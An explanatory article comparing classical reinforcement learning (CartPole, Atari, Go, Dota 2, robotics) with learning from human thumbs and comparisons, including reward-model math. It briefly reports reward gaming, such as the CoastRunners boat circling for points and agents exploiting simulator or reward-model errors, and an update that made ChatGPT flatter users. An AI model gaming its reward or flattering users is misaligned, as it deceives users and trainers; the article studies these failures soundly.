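# How reinforcement learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differs from classical reinforcement learning

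## The reinforcement learning loop, in a simulator and in a chatbot

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In classical reinforcement learning, the agent plays a game or controls a machine over many steps, usually in a simulation, and a program or an instrument supplies the score. Companies that build chatbots use closely related algorithms late in training, but the score comes from people who read what the chatbot wrote and judge it, in the simplest case by clicking a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

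Both kinds of training share one vocabulary. It grew up on the classical side and is easiest to learn there.

### Balancing a pole

CartPole is a standard exercise for beginners. A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The problem goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson. *Cart Pole*, a page in the manual for Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice tasks, gives the current rules.

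The *state* describes the situation in which the agent chooses. In CartPole it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle is changing. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. CartPole has only two, a push to the left and a push to the right, both with the same fixed force. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An engineer could write one by hand, such as pushing towards the side to which the pole leans, but modern policies are usually neural networks. The network starts out pushing more or less at random, and learning means changing its internal numbers until the useful pushes become likely.

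The *environment* is whatever determines the next state, and the move from one state to the next is a *transition*. In CartPole, a few equations of physics determine where the cart and the pole are after a push. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the same force changes the cart's velocity by different amounts depending on the angle of the pole. A *simulator* is a program that acts as the environment and that the experimenter can run and reset at will.

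The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, including the last. An *episode* is one complete run, after which the learner starts again. It begins with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. In Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, one command resets the task, and another carries out an action and returns the new observation and the reward. The same program supplies both, as many times as the learner calls it.

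An agent that cared only about its next reward would learn little from CartPole, since every push earns 1, the fatal ones included. Its goal is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. Classical work usually gives later rewards less weight: it multiplies a reward that arrives *t* steps after the start by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the pole stays up for 20 steps and that γ is 0.99. The return is then

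1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹ = (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 18.2.

Without discounting, the total would be 20. With it, the twentieth reward adds only about 0.83, and a perfect episode of 500 steps comes to about 99.3. Even if the pole never fell, the total could not exceed 100. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that one reason for discounting is to keep the sum finite in tasks with no natural end. Wolfe's *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* adds that distant rewards are less certain and that waiting for them is undesirable in itself.

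The learner's task is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over the random starting positions and the policy's own random choices. The rewards don't identify which pushes were good. If the pole falls at step 20, the mistake may have come at step 12, and the only sign of it in the rewards is that they stop when the pole falls.

### The same words for a chatbot

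A chatbot is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of a word. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the LLaMA models, which choose among about 32,000 tokens. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, including any earlier conversation. The model writes its response, the *reply*, one token at a time, adding each new token to the text before it picks the next.

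Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent and well informed, but it has learned to continue a text as its source would have, which differs from helping the person who asked. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. They add that for many requests nobody can write the user's real aim as a formula, and give the example of someone who wants to be amused.

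The next stage is called *post-training*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes the usual order. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models, and then reinforcement learning begins. The chatbot can therefore already write a decent reply when it receives its first reward, whereas the CartPole agent starts reinforcement learning unable to balance the pole.

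A user asks a chatbot, "Why did my bread not rise?" That text is the starting state. The language model is the policy, and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.3 to "The" and 0.2 to "Your". The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, say "Your". That token is the action, and the new state is the question followed by "Your". The process repeats, adding "yeast", "may" and so on, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The user reads that the water was probably too hot, recognises the mistake, and clicks the thumbs-up. That click is the only judgement on a reply that may have taken 150 actions.

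The click does not change the model immediately, but the company can store it with the prompt and the reply, and a later training run can use many such records to score new replies. In the loop that OpenAI describes, the model receives a prompt and writes responses, the company's reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In RLHF the rating typically comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on stored human judgements to predict how people would judge a new reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats the separation of human feedback from the model's training as essential to the method's practicality, because the learner never has to wait for a human.

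The table shows CartPole and the chatbot side by side. It draws on Lambert's comparison of standard reinforcement learning with RLHF, in which the action is the whole reply rather than a single token.

| Term | CartPole | Chatbot under RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| State | Four numbers | The prompt, plus any tokens written so far |
| Action | A push left or right | A whole reply (or, in finer grain, one token) |
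| Policy at the start | Random | A pretrained language model |
| Transition | Simulated physics | None between replies; each token joins the text |
| Reward | 1 per step, from the simulator | One score per reply, from a reward model |
| Discount factor | Below 1, for example 0.99 | Usually 1 |
| Return | Discounted sum over all steps | The score of the reply |
| Episode | Up to 500 steps | One prompt and one reply |

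Researchers treat either a single token or the whole reply as the action, and both descriptions are correct. If the action is the whole reply, there is effectively no transition, because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model has just written. If the action is a token, the transition is trivial.

A chatbot's transitions are better described as *trivial* than as *deterministic*, the more common term in the literature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists deterministic transitions first among the differences from classical reinforcement learning, but CartPole's transitions are deterministic too, since chance enters its rules only through the starting position. The two settings differ in what there is to learn. A CartPole agent has to discover what a push does by dropping the pole many times, whereas no experiment is needed to know that adding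 the word "yeast" to a sentence produces one that ends in "yeast".

### Two senses of "thumbs feedback"

People often say that chatbots learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down when they mean RLHF in general, which covers any training in which human approval supplies the reward. Strictly, thumbs feedback is a yes-or-no judgement on one reply, given by a *user*, someone using the product for their own purposes. A *rater* is paid to judge replies under written guidelines.

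Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly enough to include yes-or-no verdicts, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, along with numerical scores, comparisons, corrections and comments in ordinary language. But most published RLHF has relied on paid raters who compare replies. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular language models, and the common practice is to train on rankings. The rater sees two or more replies to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale that also records by how much. He puts a smaller contract for this work at about $500,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says comparisons are preferred because an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can usually tell which of two paragraphs is better.

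Clicks from users are cheap and plentiful by comparison, and many products collect them. Lambert says that some companies train on this data while others use it only to compare models, and he lists methods that learn from single up-or-down labels among those researchers have explored in less detail. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on ChatGPT's responses among the signals OpenAI uses to train its models.

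Reinforcement learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in the strict sense, where users' clicks are the training signal, does exist, but there is much less public evidence about it than about RLHF in general. A finding about paid raters who compare two replies does not automatically apply to users who rate a single reply. It applies if its cause is something both methods share, such as the reward model, but it may not if its cause is who is judging or what they were asked.

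### Where the difficulty lies

The two examples suggest that the hard part of classical reinforcement learning is the environment, while the hard part of RLHF is the reward. CartPole's reward takes one line of code, and the agent's whole difficulty is learning how pushes move a pole. The chatbot's environment also takes one line, but it is difficult to judge whether the resulting text is any good.

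Imagining a perfect version of each component helps show which part is hard. A perfect reward wouldn't help the CartPole agent, which already has one, but an engineer with perfect knowledge of the physics could calculate the right push. The chatbot's trainers would gain nothing from a perfect account of how tokens are added to a text. A perfect judge of replies would solve most of their problem, but the model would still have to find good replies among an astronomical number of possible ones.

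Before its chapter on RLHF, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers methods that assume the learner knows or can observe the reward. The RLHF chapter has to drop that assumption. Chaudhari and colleagues centre their analysis on the reward function. OpenAI, despite its commercial incentive to settle the matter, calls the choice of the right reward signals "a difficult question".

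The claim depends on using the word *environment* narrowly, to mean only whatever determines the next state. Lambert points out that classical practice treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the environment of RLHF "partly social" because people supply the reward. If the environment includes the reward, it makes no sense to ask whether the environment or the reward is harder.

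CartPole may make classical reinforcement learning look easier than it usually is, because "keep the pole up" is unusually easy to put into code. Kaufmann and colleagues motivate RLHF by designers' difficulty in specifying rewards for *ordinary* reinforcement learning, and ask what formula would suit a household robot or a car in a busy city. RLHF also predates its use in chatbots. Chaudhari and colleagues recount that it first became popular in 2017 as a way to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games from human preferences, without access to a reward function. These systems had both human judges and a demanding environment, so the source of the reward and the difficulty of the environment can vary separately. A chatbot differs from CartPole in both, so comparing the two examples cannot by itself show which difference matters.

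## Classical reinforcement learning: a computed reward and a difficult environment

People call the environment the hard part of classical reinforcement learning. CartPole is too easy to show why, but researchers spent years on some tasks in video games, the board game Go and robotics, even though a few lines of code could compute the reward.

### What a simulator supplies

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, presented DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the pixels on the screen. The reward was the change in the game's score, which the game already computes. But the researchers counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would work for games that award ten points at a time and games that award thousands.

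For each joystick action, DQN's network estimates a quantity called Q(s, a). This is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as possible from then on. During training, a program compares this estimate with

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward that followed the action plus the discounted estimate for the best action *a′* in the next state *s′*. It then adjusts the network to narrow the gap. No person takes part at any point.

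Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 games for 50 million frames per game, which came to about 38 days of play because the agent saw only every fourth frame. DQN reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games, so *Learning to Play* (2026) overstates the result when it credits DQN with human-level play on all 49. Still, the same architecture and training procedure served every game, although, as *Learning to Play* notes, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

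The reward in Go is simpler still. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. When a game ends, the software applies the rules and gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, with no reward for earlier moves. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the rules of Go. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the moves the search preferred and the result of the game.

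AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger version played 29 million games in 40 days. At one minute per game, a person would have needed about 240 working years to judge them all. The software judges each game almost instantly and at almost no cost, and it always scores the same final position the same way.

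An exact reward also lets researchers check whether a shortcut is safe. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games it estimated were almost certainly lost. That replaced the true result with a guess, so Silver and colleagues switched resignation off in a tenth of the games and had the program play them to the end. They used the outcomes to set the resignation threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

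The reward in Go doesn't depend on what experts think of a move. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

### Rewards the agent never finds

An agent can't learn from an exact reward it never receives. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns the first points by picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down ladders, cross by a rope and jump over a rolling skull. Falling too far or touching the skull loses a life. The player earns no points for getting closer to the key, and DQN scored 0 on the game.

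DQN's method of trying new things was to take a random action every so often and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. In the absence of rewards, the estimates say nothing useful, so the agent depends on luck. Suppose that reaching the key took only 30 correct decisions in a row, and that a random choice had a one-in-three chance of being right each time. The agent would succeed about once in 3³⁰ attempts, or once in 200 trillion. (A pretrained language model rarely starts from such complete ignorance.)

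One remedy is to start training episodes closer to the reward. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started episodes from positions saved while people played. They report a substantial improvement over earlier methods on Montezuma's Revenge and on Private Eye, another hard game. But the method needs a person who can already play, and a simulator that can restart from any saved position, because the physical world can't be reset this way.

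Another remedy rewards the agent for novelty. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes a bonus that is high when the agent reaches a state unlike those it has seen and shrinks as the state becomes familiar. In the simplest designs, the bonus falls with the number of visits *N*, for example as 1/√N. An agent that has fully explored the first room of the temple then gets more reward by leaving it, even though the game has awarded no points. Agents given bonuses of this kind have scored above the human baseline on Montezuma's Revenge.

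Novelty is hard to define. Puigdomènech and colleagues describe an agent in a busy city. If every small visual change counts as new, the agent can collect the bonus by standing still and watching the traffic. Their earlier program, Never Give Up, therefore measured novelty only in features that the agent's actions could affect. It also combined a bonus for states new to the current episode with a bonus for states new to training as a whole. Agent57 added a controller that learns, during training, how much to explore and how heavily to discount later rewards.

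Agent57 was the first program to score above the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher average over all the games, but Agent57 did better on the hardest ones. At the fifth percentile of the set, Agent57 scored 117% of the human baseline and MuZero scored 0.03%.

Researchers therefore dealt with hard environments partly by inventing a new reward, which could go wrong in its own way. They were free to experiment because they could still check the results against the game's score, which was low when a novelty bonus was bad.

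### Twenty thousand decisions

In other games the agent receives rewards but can't easily tell what earned them. Atari's Skiing imposes the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run, after the agent has made thousands of choices. Puigdomènech and colleagues classify the game as a problem of long-term *credit assignment*, working out which of many actions earned a later reward.

A much larger case is Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game mostly by playing against itself. The game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and the program acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game, while a chess game usually lasts 80 moves and a Go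 game 150. At each decision OpenAI Five chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, and it sees only the parts of the map near its own team.

The discount factor matters a great deal at this length. Berner and colleagues express it as a horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still count:

H = T / (1 − γ),

where *T* is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. The table applies the formula to three discount factors and adds the weight that each gives to a reward 20,000 decisions away.

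| Discount factor | Horizon in game time | Weight of a reward 20,000 decisions later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, as in the CartPole example | 13 seconds | About 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 0.99926 | 3 minutes | About 4 in 10 million |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | About 4 in 100 |

With CartPole's discount factor, a win would have practically no value at the start of a game. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the program's discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, the value in the last row. Berner and colleagues tested the effect by taking an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continuing its training with longer ones. The agent won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), but the gains became smaller.

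A high discount factor makes distant rewards count, but it doesn't identify the actions that led to them. The learning algorithm processed only 16 decisions at a time, about two seconds of play. To account for later rewards, it used a *value function*, a part of the network that estimates the reward still to come from the current situation. If the estimate drops over two seconds, the actions in those two seconds were probably bad, even if the game has half an hour left.

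The value function has to learn from the same distant rewards, and it does so by working backwards from the end of the game. Berner and colleagues explain the procedure for a similar predictor, which estimates the chance of winning. For the last segment of a game, the training target is the actual result. For each earlier segment, the target is the predictor's own estimate at the end of that segment. Over many games, information about what leads to victory spreads from the final minutes back to the opening. In the first game of OpenAI Five's match against the world champions, the estimate fell about five minutes in, when the human team killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession. It rose to 95% at around 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five had killed three of the human team's heroes.

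This way of learning requires an enormous amount of play. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and at full scale it processed about a million frames per second. The games also had to be fresh. In smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the agent from ever becoming competent. The agent trained on games about as fast as the simulators produced them. The project would have been impossible if each reward had cost money or taken a minute to obtain.

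OpenAI Five beat the champions two games to none in April 2019. The public then played 7,257 games against it and lost 99.4% of them. The program's wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, but it still won 99% of the rest. A more serious limitation is that it supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. "Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that the same methods could solve other two-team contests if hundreds of thousands of copies of the environment can run in parallel.

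### From a simulated hand to a real one

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five learned in the same game they later competed in. A robot trained in simulation, however, has to work in the physical world, and no simulator reproduces friction, flexible materials and worn motors exactly. Training on the robot itself avoids this mismatch, but a physical robot hand breaks and can gather experience only in real time.

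In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a policy for a human-like robot hand entirely in simulation, with about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and then ran it on the physical hand. A conventional program worked out which face of the cube to turn next, so the policy only had to learn to turn the faces and rotate the cube in one hand without dropping it.

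The team used *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulation's physical properties, such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers, from one episode to the next within set ranges. A policy that works throughout these ranges has a fair chance of working in the real world, as long as real conditions resemble some setting within them. OpenAI also automated the choice of ranges. Training began with a single setting, and the software widened a property's range whenever the policy performed well at its edge. Because the policy had a memory, it could also adjust to the particular hand and cube during an episode.

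On the real hand, the best policy completed the solution in 60% of attempts from a moderately scrambled cube and in 20% from the hardest scrambles. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only ten attempts. The results do show that a policy trained in a simulator can work in the real world, but considerably less reliably. Randomisation also covers only the properties that someone thought to vary.

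OpenAI's game-playing project used a milder form of the same idea. Berner and colleagues varied the heroes and the items those heroes bought from game to game, so that the program would meet a wider range of situations than its usual style of play would produce. The game's publisher also kept changing the rules, which created a problem familiar to robotics engineers. The team modified the program or its environment about every two weeks and developed ways to transfer what the old network had learned to the new one.

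### Learning how the environment works

The Rubik's-cube team could at least write a simulator, but for many tasks no simulator exists or it is too slow, and the agent has to learn for itself how the environment behaves. It can do so implicitly, as DQN does by learning which actions lead to reward, or it can learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and then practise inside those predictions.

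DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), is the best-known recent example. It alternates between three activities. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the results. The world model learns from this data to compress each observation into a short code and to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The policy then trains on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. The sequences are short because prediction errors accumulate, and a policy trained for long inside a wrong model learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

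With one set of settings, DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. It also learned, without human examples, to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep to reach a diamond. The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on this route, the first time it reached that milestone in an episode. The reward was simple to compute, but the designers had divided the task into steps for the agent.

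*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the successor, Dreamer 4. The researchers trained a world model on recorded Minecraft play, then improved the policy inside the model without further access to the game. The agent obtained diamonds, but in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. A learned model can therefore replace the simulator during training, but the resulting agent is currently much less reliable on long tasks.

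A world model such as DreamerV3's predicts rewards as well as states, so a policy can exploit its errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's errors in RLHF. But when DreamerV3's agent returns to the game, it receives the true reward, which corrects the world model's estimate without human feedback.

### The boat that did not finish the race

The reward can be hard to design too, although much of the effort goes into exploration, long horizons and physics. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016).

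People who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward and assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circle to arrive as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

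The score in CoastRunners was as exact, consistent and easy to compute as the result of a game of Go, but it failed as a reward because it measured something other than what the researchers wanted. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since circling earned the highest return the agent had found, and a stronger algorithm would only have learned to circle more efficiently.

Kaufmann and colleagues list similar cases, including an agent that left a game early to avoid the penalties for continuing, and agents that exploited flaws in a simulator's physics. In the physics cases, the reward may be reasonable, but the simulator is partly at fault because it lets the agent earn the reward in a way that the real world would not.

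### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add intermediate rewards, a practice called *reward shaping*, because an agent that receives nothing until it succeeds may never succeed. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that shaping tends to reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

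Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this trap, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might express how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Over an episode that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

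[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the final state remain, and the designer removes the final term by giving every final state a potential of zero. (In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the final term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.) The total is therefore −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Since the agent doesn't choose where it starts, the hints shift the return of every policy by the same amount, and the policy that was best without them is still best.

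Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bicycle rides from a point with potential 2 to one with potential 3 and back. The outward leg earns 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. The return leg earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, which becomes −1.08 after discounting, so the circle earns −0.38 in total. Under the original scheme, the outward leg earned a reward and the return leg carried no penalty, so every circle earned a positive reward.

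Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any hint without this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the hint changes which policy is best. A designer who knows nothing about the environment in advance therefore cannot assume such a hint is safe.

A poor choice of potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it harder to find. The theorem also holds whether or not the designer's original reward was a good one, so adding hints of this form to the score in CoastRunners would leave circling just as rewarding as before.

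Many successful systems use rewards that lack Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee. OpenAI Five's designers wanted it to win, but its reward also included signals such as heroes dying and resources collected. A bonus for each kill does not fit Ng, Harada and Russell's form if it is never subtracted later in the game. Berner and colleagues say the extra signals were important for training, and that the team chose them at the start from its knowledge of the game and found they worked fairly well with only minor changes. They also think the signals probably influenced the program's style of play.

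### Which computed rewards deserve trust

A computed reward is safe when the number is itself the aim. In Go, the aim is to win under the rules, and the software applies those rules. Silver and colleagues still had to choose which rules to use, because the scoring systems that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, as computer Go games often do. They trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which does not have this problem. They scored the tournament games under Chinese rules, and the difference did no visible harm.

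A reward can come from a game's own rules and still be a poor one, as the points in CoastRunners were. A game's designers choose points to guide and entertain human players, who already know that they are in a race. Winning is a better reward, but it is usually rare, which makes exploration and credit assignment difficult again. OpenAI Five's training reward combined winning with points for events, such as kills, that the team guessed would help. Matches then tested that guess, because winning a match does not depend on how many points the team assigned to a kill.

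Outside games, designers often have no equivalent of a game's final result to reward. The reward for the Rubik's-cube hand rose as the cube approached its next target position, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. Progress and drops are easy to measure in a simulator, but the team had to decide that a drop should cancel out four successes, and it chose numbers that worked. The choice was fairly harmless because anyone can see whether the hand has solved the cube.

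Driving has no such simple test. Suppose a designer gives a car one point per kilometre and deducts 100 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, if a crash also forfeits the trip's points, this reward favours driving over staying parked as long as the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11. No one would accept a risk that high, yet a penalty of 100 doesn't look careless. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and colleagues applied similar checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. A larger penalty would help with crashes, but the designer would still have to set penalties for hard braking, blocking an ambulance and frightening a cyclist.

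The environment is therefore the hard part of classical reinforcement learning when the task is a contest with a clear winner, as in most of the field's famous successes. For a household robot or a self-driving car, the environment is difficult and the reward is also hard to define. A program can calculate such a reward exactly, but the weights it uses are somebody's judgement, made before training starts. Alternatively, people can judge the behaviour itself, which researchers have also done in simulators.

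## From thumbs and comparisons to a number

### Training an agent by hand

People rewarded agents by hand well before anyone trained a chatbot this way. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The trainer needs to recognise good behaviour, but doesn't need to know how to program or even how to perform the task. Knox and Stone told people training an agent to play Tetris that they would have about 10 minutes to practise and 15 for the real session.

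A TAMER agent uses these signals to train a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the signal the trainer would give to action *a* in state *s*. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, rather than adding up the signals as a game-playing agent adds up points. Each time the trainer reacts, the agent compares the reaction with the prediction and corrects the model. It makes no correction when the trainer does nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

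Ĥ resembles Q, which DQN estimates for Atari games, but Q covers all future reward, while Ĥ covers only the trainer's immediate reaction. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer considers a move's long-term effects before reacting, so the agent can aim for immediate approval. The trainer therefore does most of the credit assignment. The trainer also guides exploration, since repeated disapproval lowers the prediction for an action until the agent tries another. In both tasks Knox and Stone tested, TAMER agents reached a good policy in fewer episodes than algorithms that learned without a trainer.

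The method requires a person to keep up with the agent. A trainer cannot react to every step when the agent takes several per second, and nobody can watch the thousands of hours of play that learning an Atari game may require.

### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train agents on that much experience with only a few hours of human work. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in a simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximize the reward predicted by a reward model. Software picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip in each pair. The reward model learns from all the comparisons collected so far.

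The researchers first tested this on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons improved substantially in most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than a standard agent trained on the game's own score.

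They then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. The training took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles and velocities, and no human could demonstrate one with that robot's body.

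Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. They also tested both formats with a program that answered from the true reward, which removed human error. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on the reward totals, whose scale varied widely. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also records only a sign, so the robotics result doesn't show that thumbs would do worse than comparisons.

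### Why a person can't score every reply

Suppose a company samples 5 million replies while training a chatbot, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Judging them all would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly 21 years of full-time work for one person. A thousand people could finish in about a week, but the company would need to hire them again for the next training run.

A reward model avoids this by generalising from fewer judgements. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Even free labels would therefore have cut the total cost by only about 60%.

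For a chatbot, the reward model is usually a modified language model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction. Engineers remove the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and replace it with a layer that outputs a single score, *r*, for the prompt and complete reply. The score has no meaning until it is tied to human labels by a formula.

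### Training on comparisons

The usual formula for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If two replies have the same score, the model predicts that a rater will choose each half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that the rater will choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the difference between two chess players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one will beat the other.

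Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose reply A scores 1 point more than reply B, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chooses B. The update raises the score of the chosen reply and lowers the other, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make. That strength is 0.27 if the rater makes the expected choice, A, and 0.73 if the rater makes the surprising one, B.

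Raters make careless mistakes, but the formula gives such mistakes a very low probability when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The formula also leaves out how strongly the rater preferred one reply. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work on RLHF recorded preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a choice between A and B to train the reward model.

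### Training on thumbs

A thumb applies to one reply, so the formula needs only one score:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r).

A score of 0 now means a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, 2 means 88%, and −1 means 27%. The loss is −log σ(r) after a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) after a thumbs-down. This is the cross-entropy loss, and the procedure is logistic regression with a language model in place of the usual few variables. A thumbs-down on a reply with a score of 1 gives a loss of 1.31, the same as the surprising comparison.

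The formula for thumbs is the Bradley–Terry model with the second reply's score fixed at 0. In effect, the user compares the reply with a private standard for a thumbs-up, which may vary from one request to the next.

### What each label can identify

Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to a constant. If a reward model adds 100 to the score of every reply to one prompt, its predictions do not change, because

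σ((r<sub>A</sub> + 100) − (r<sub>B</sub> + 100)) = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>).

Comparing replies to the same prompt, however many times, shows which reply raters prefer but not whether it is any good. Lambert notes that every reply in a comparison may be wrong, and the preferred one may only be less wrong than the others.

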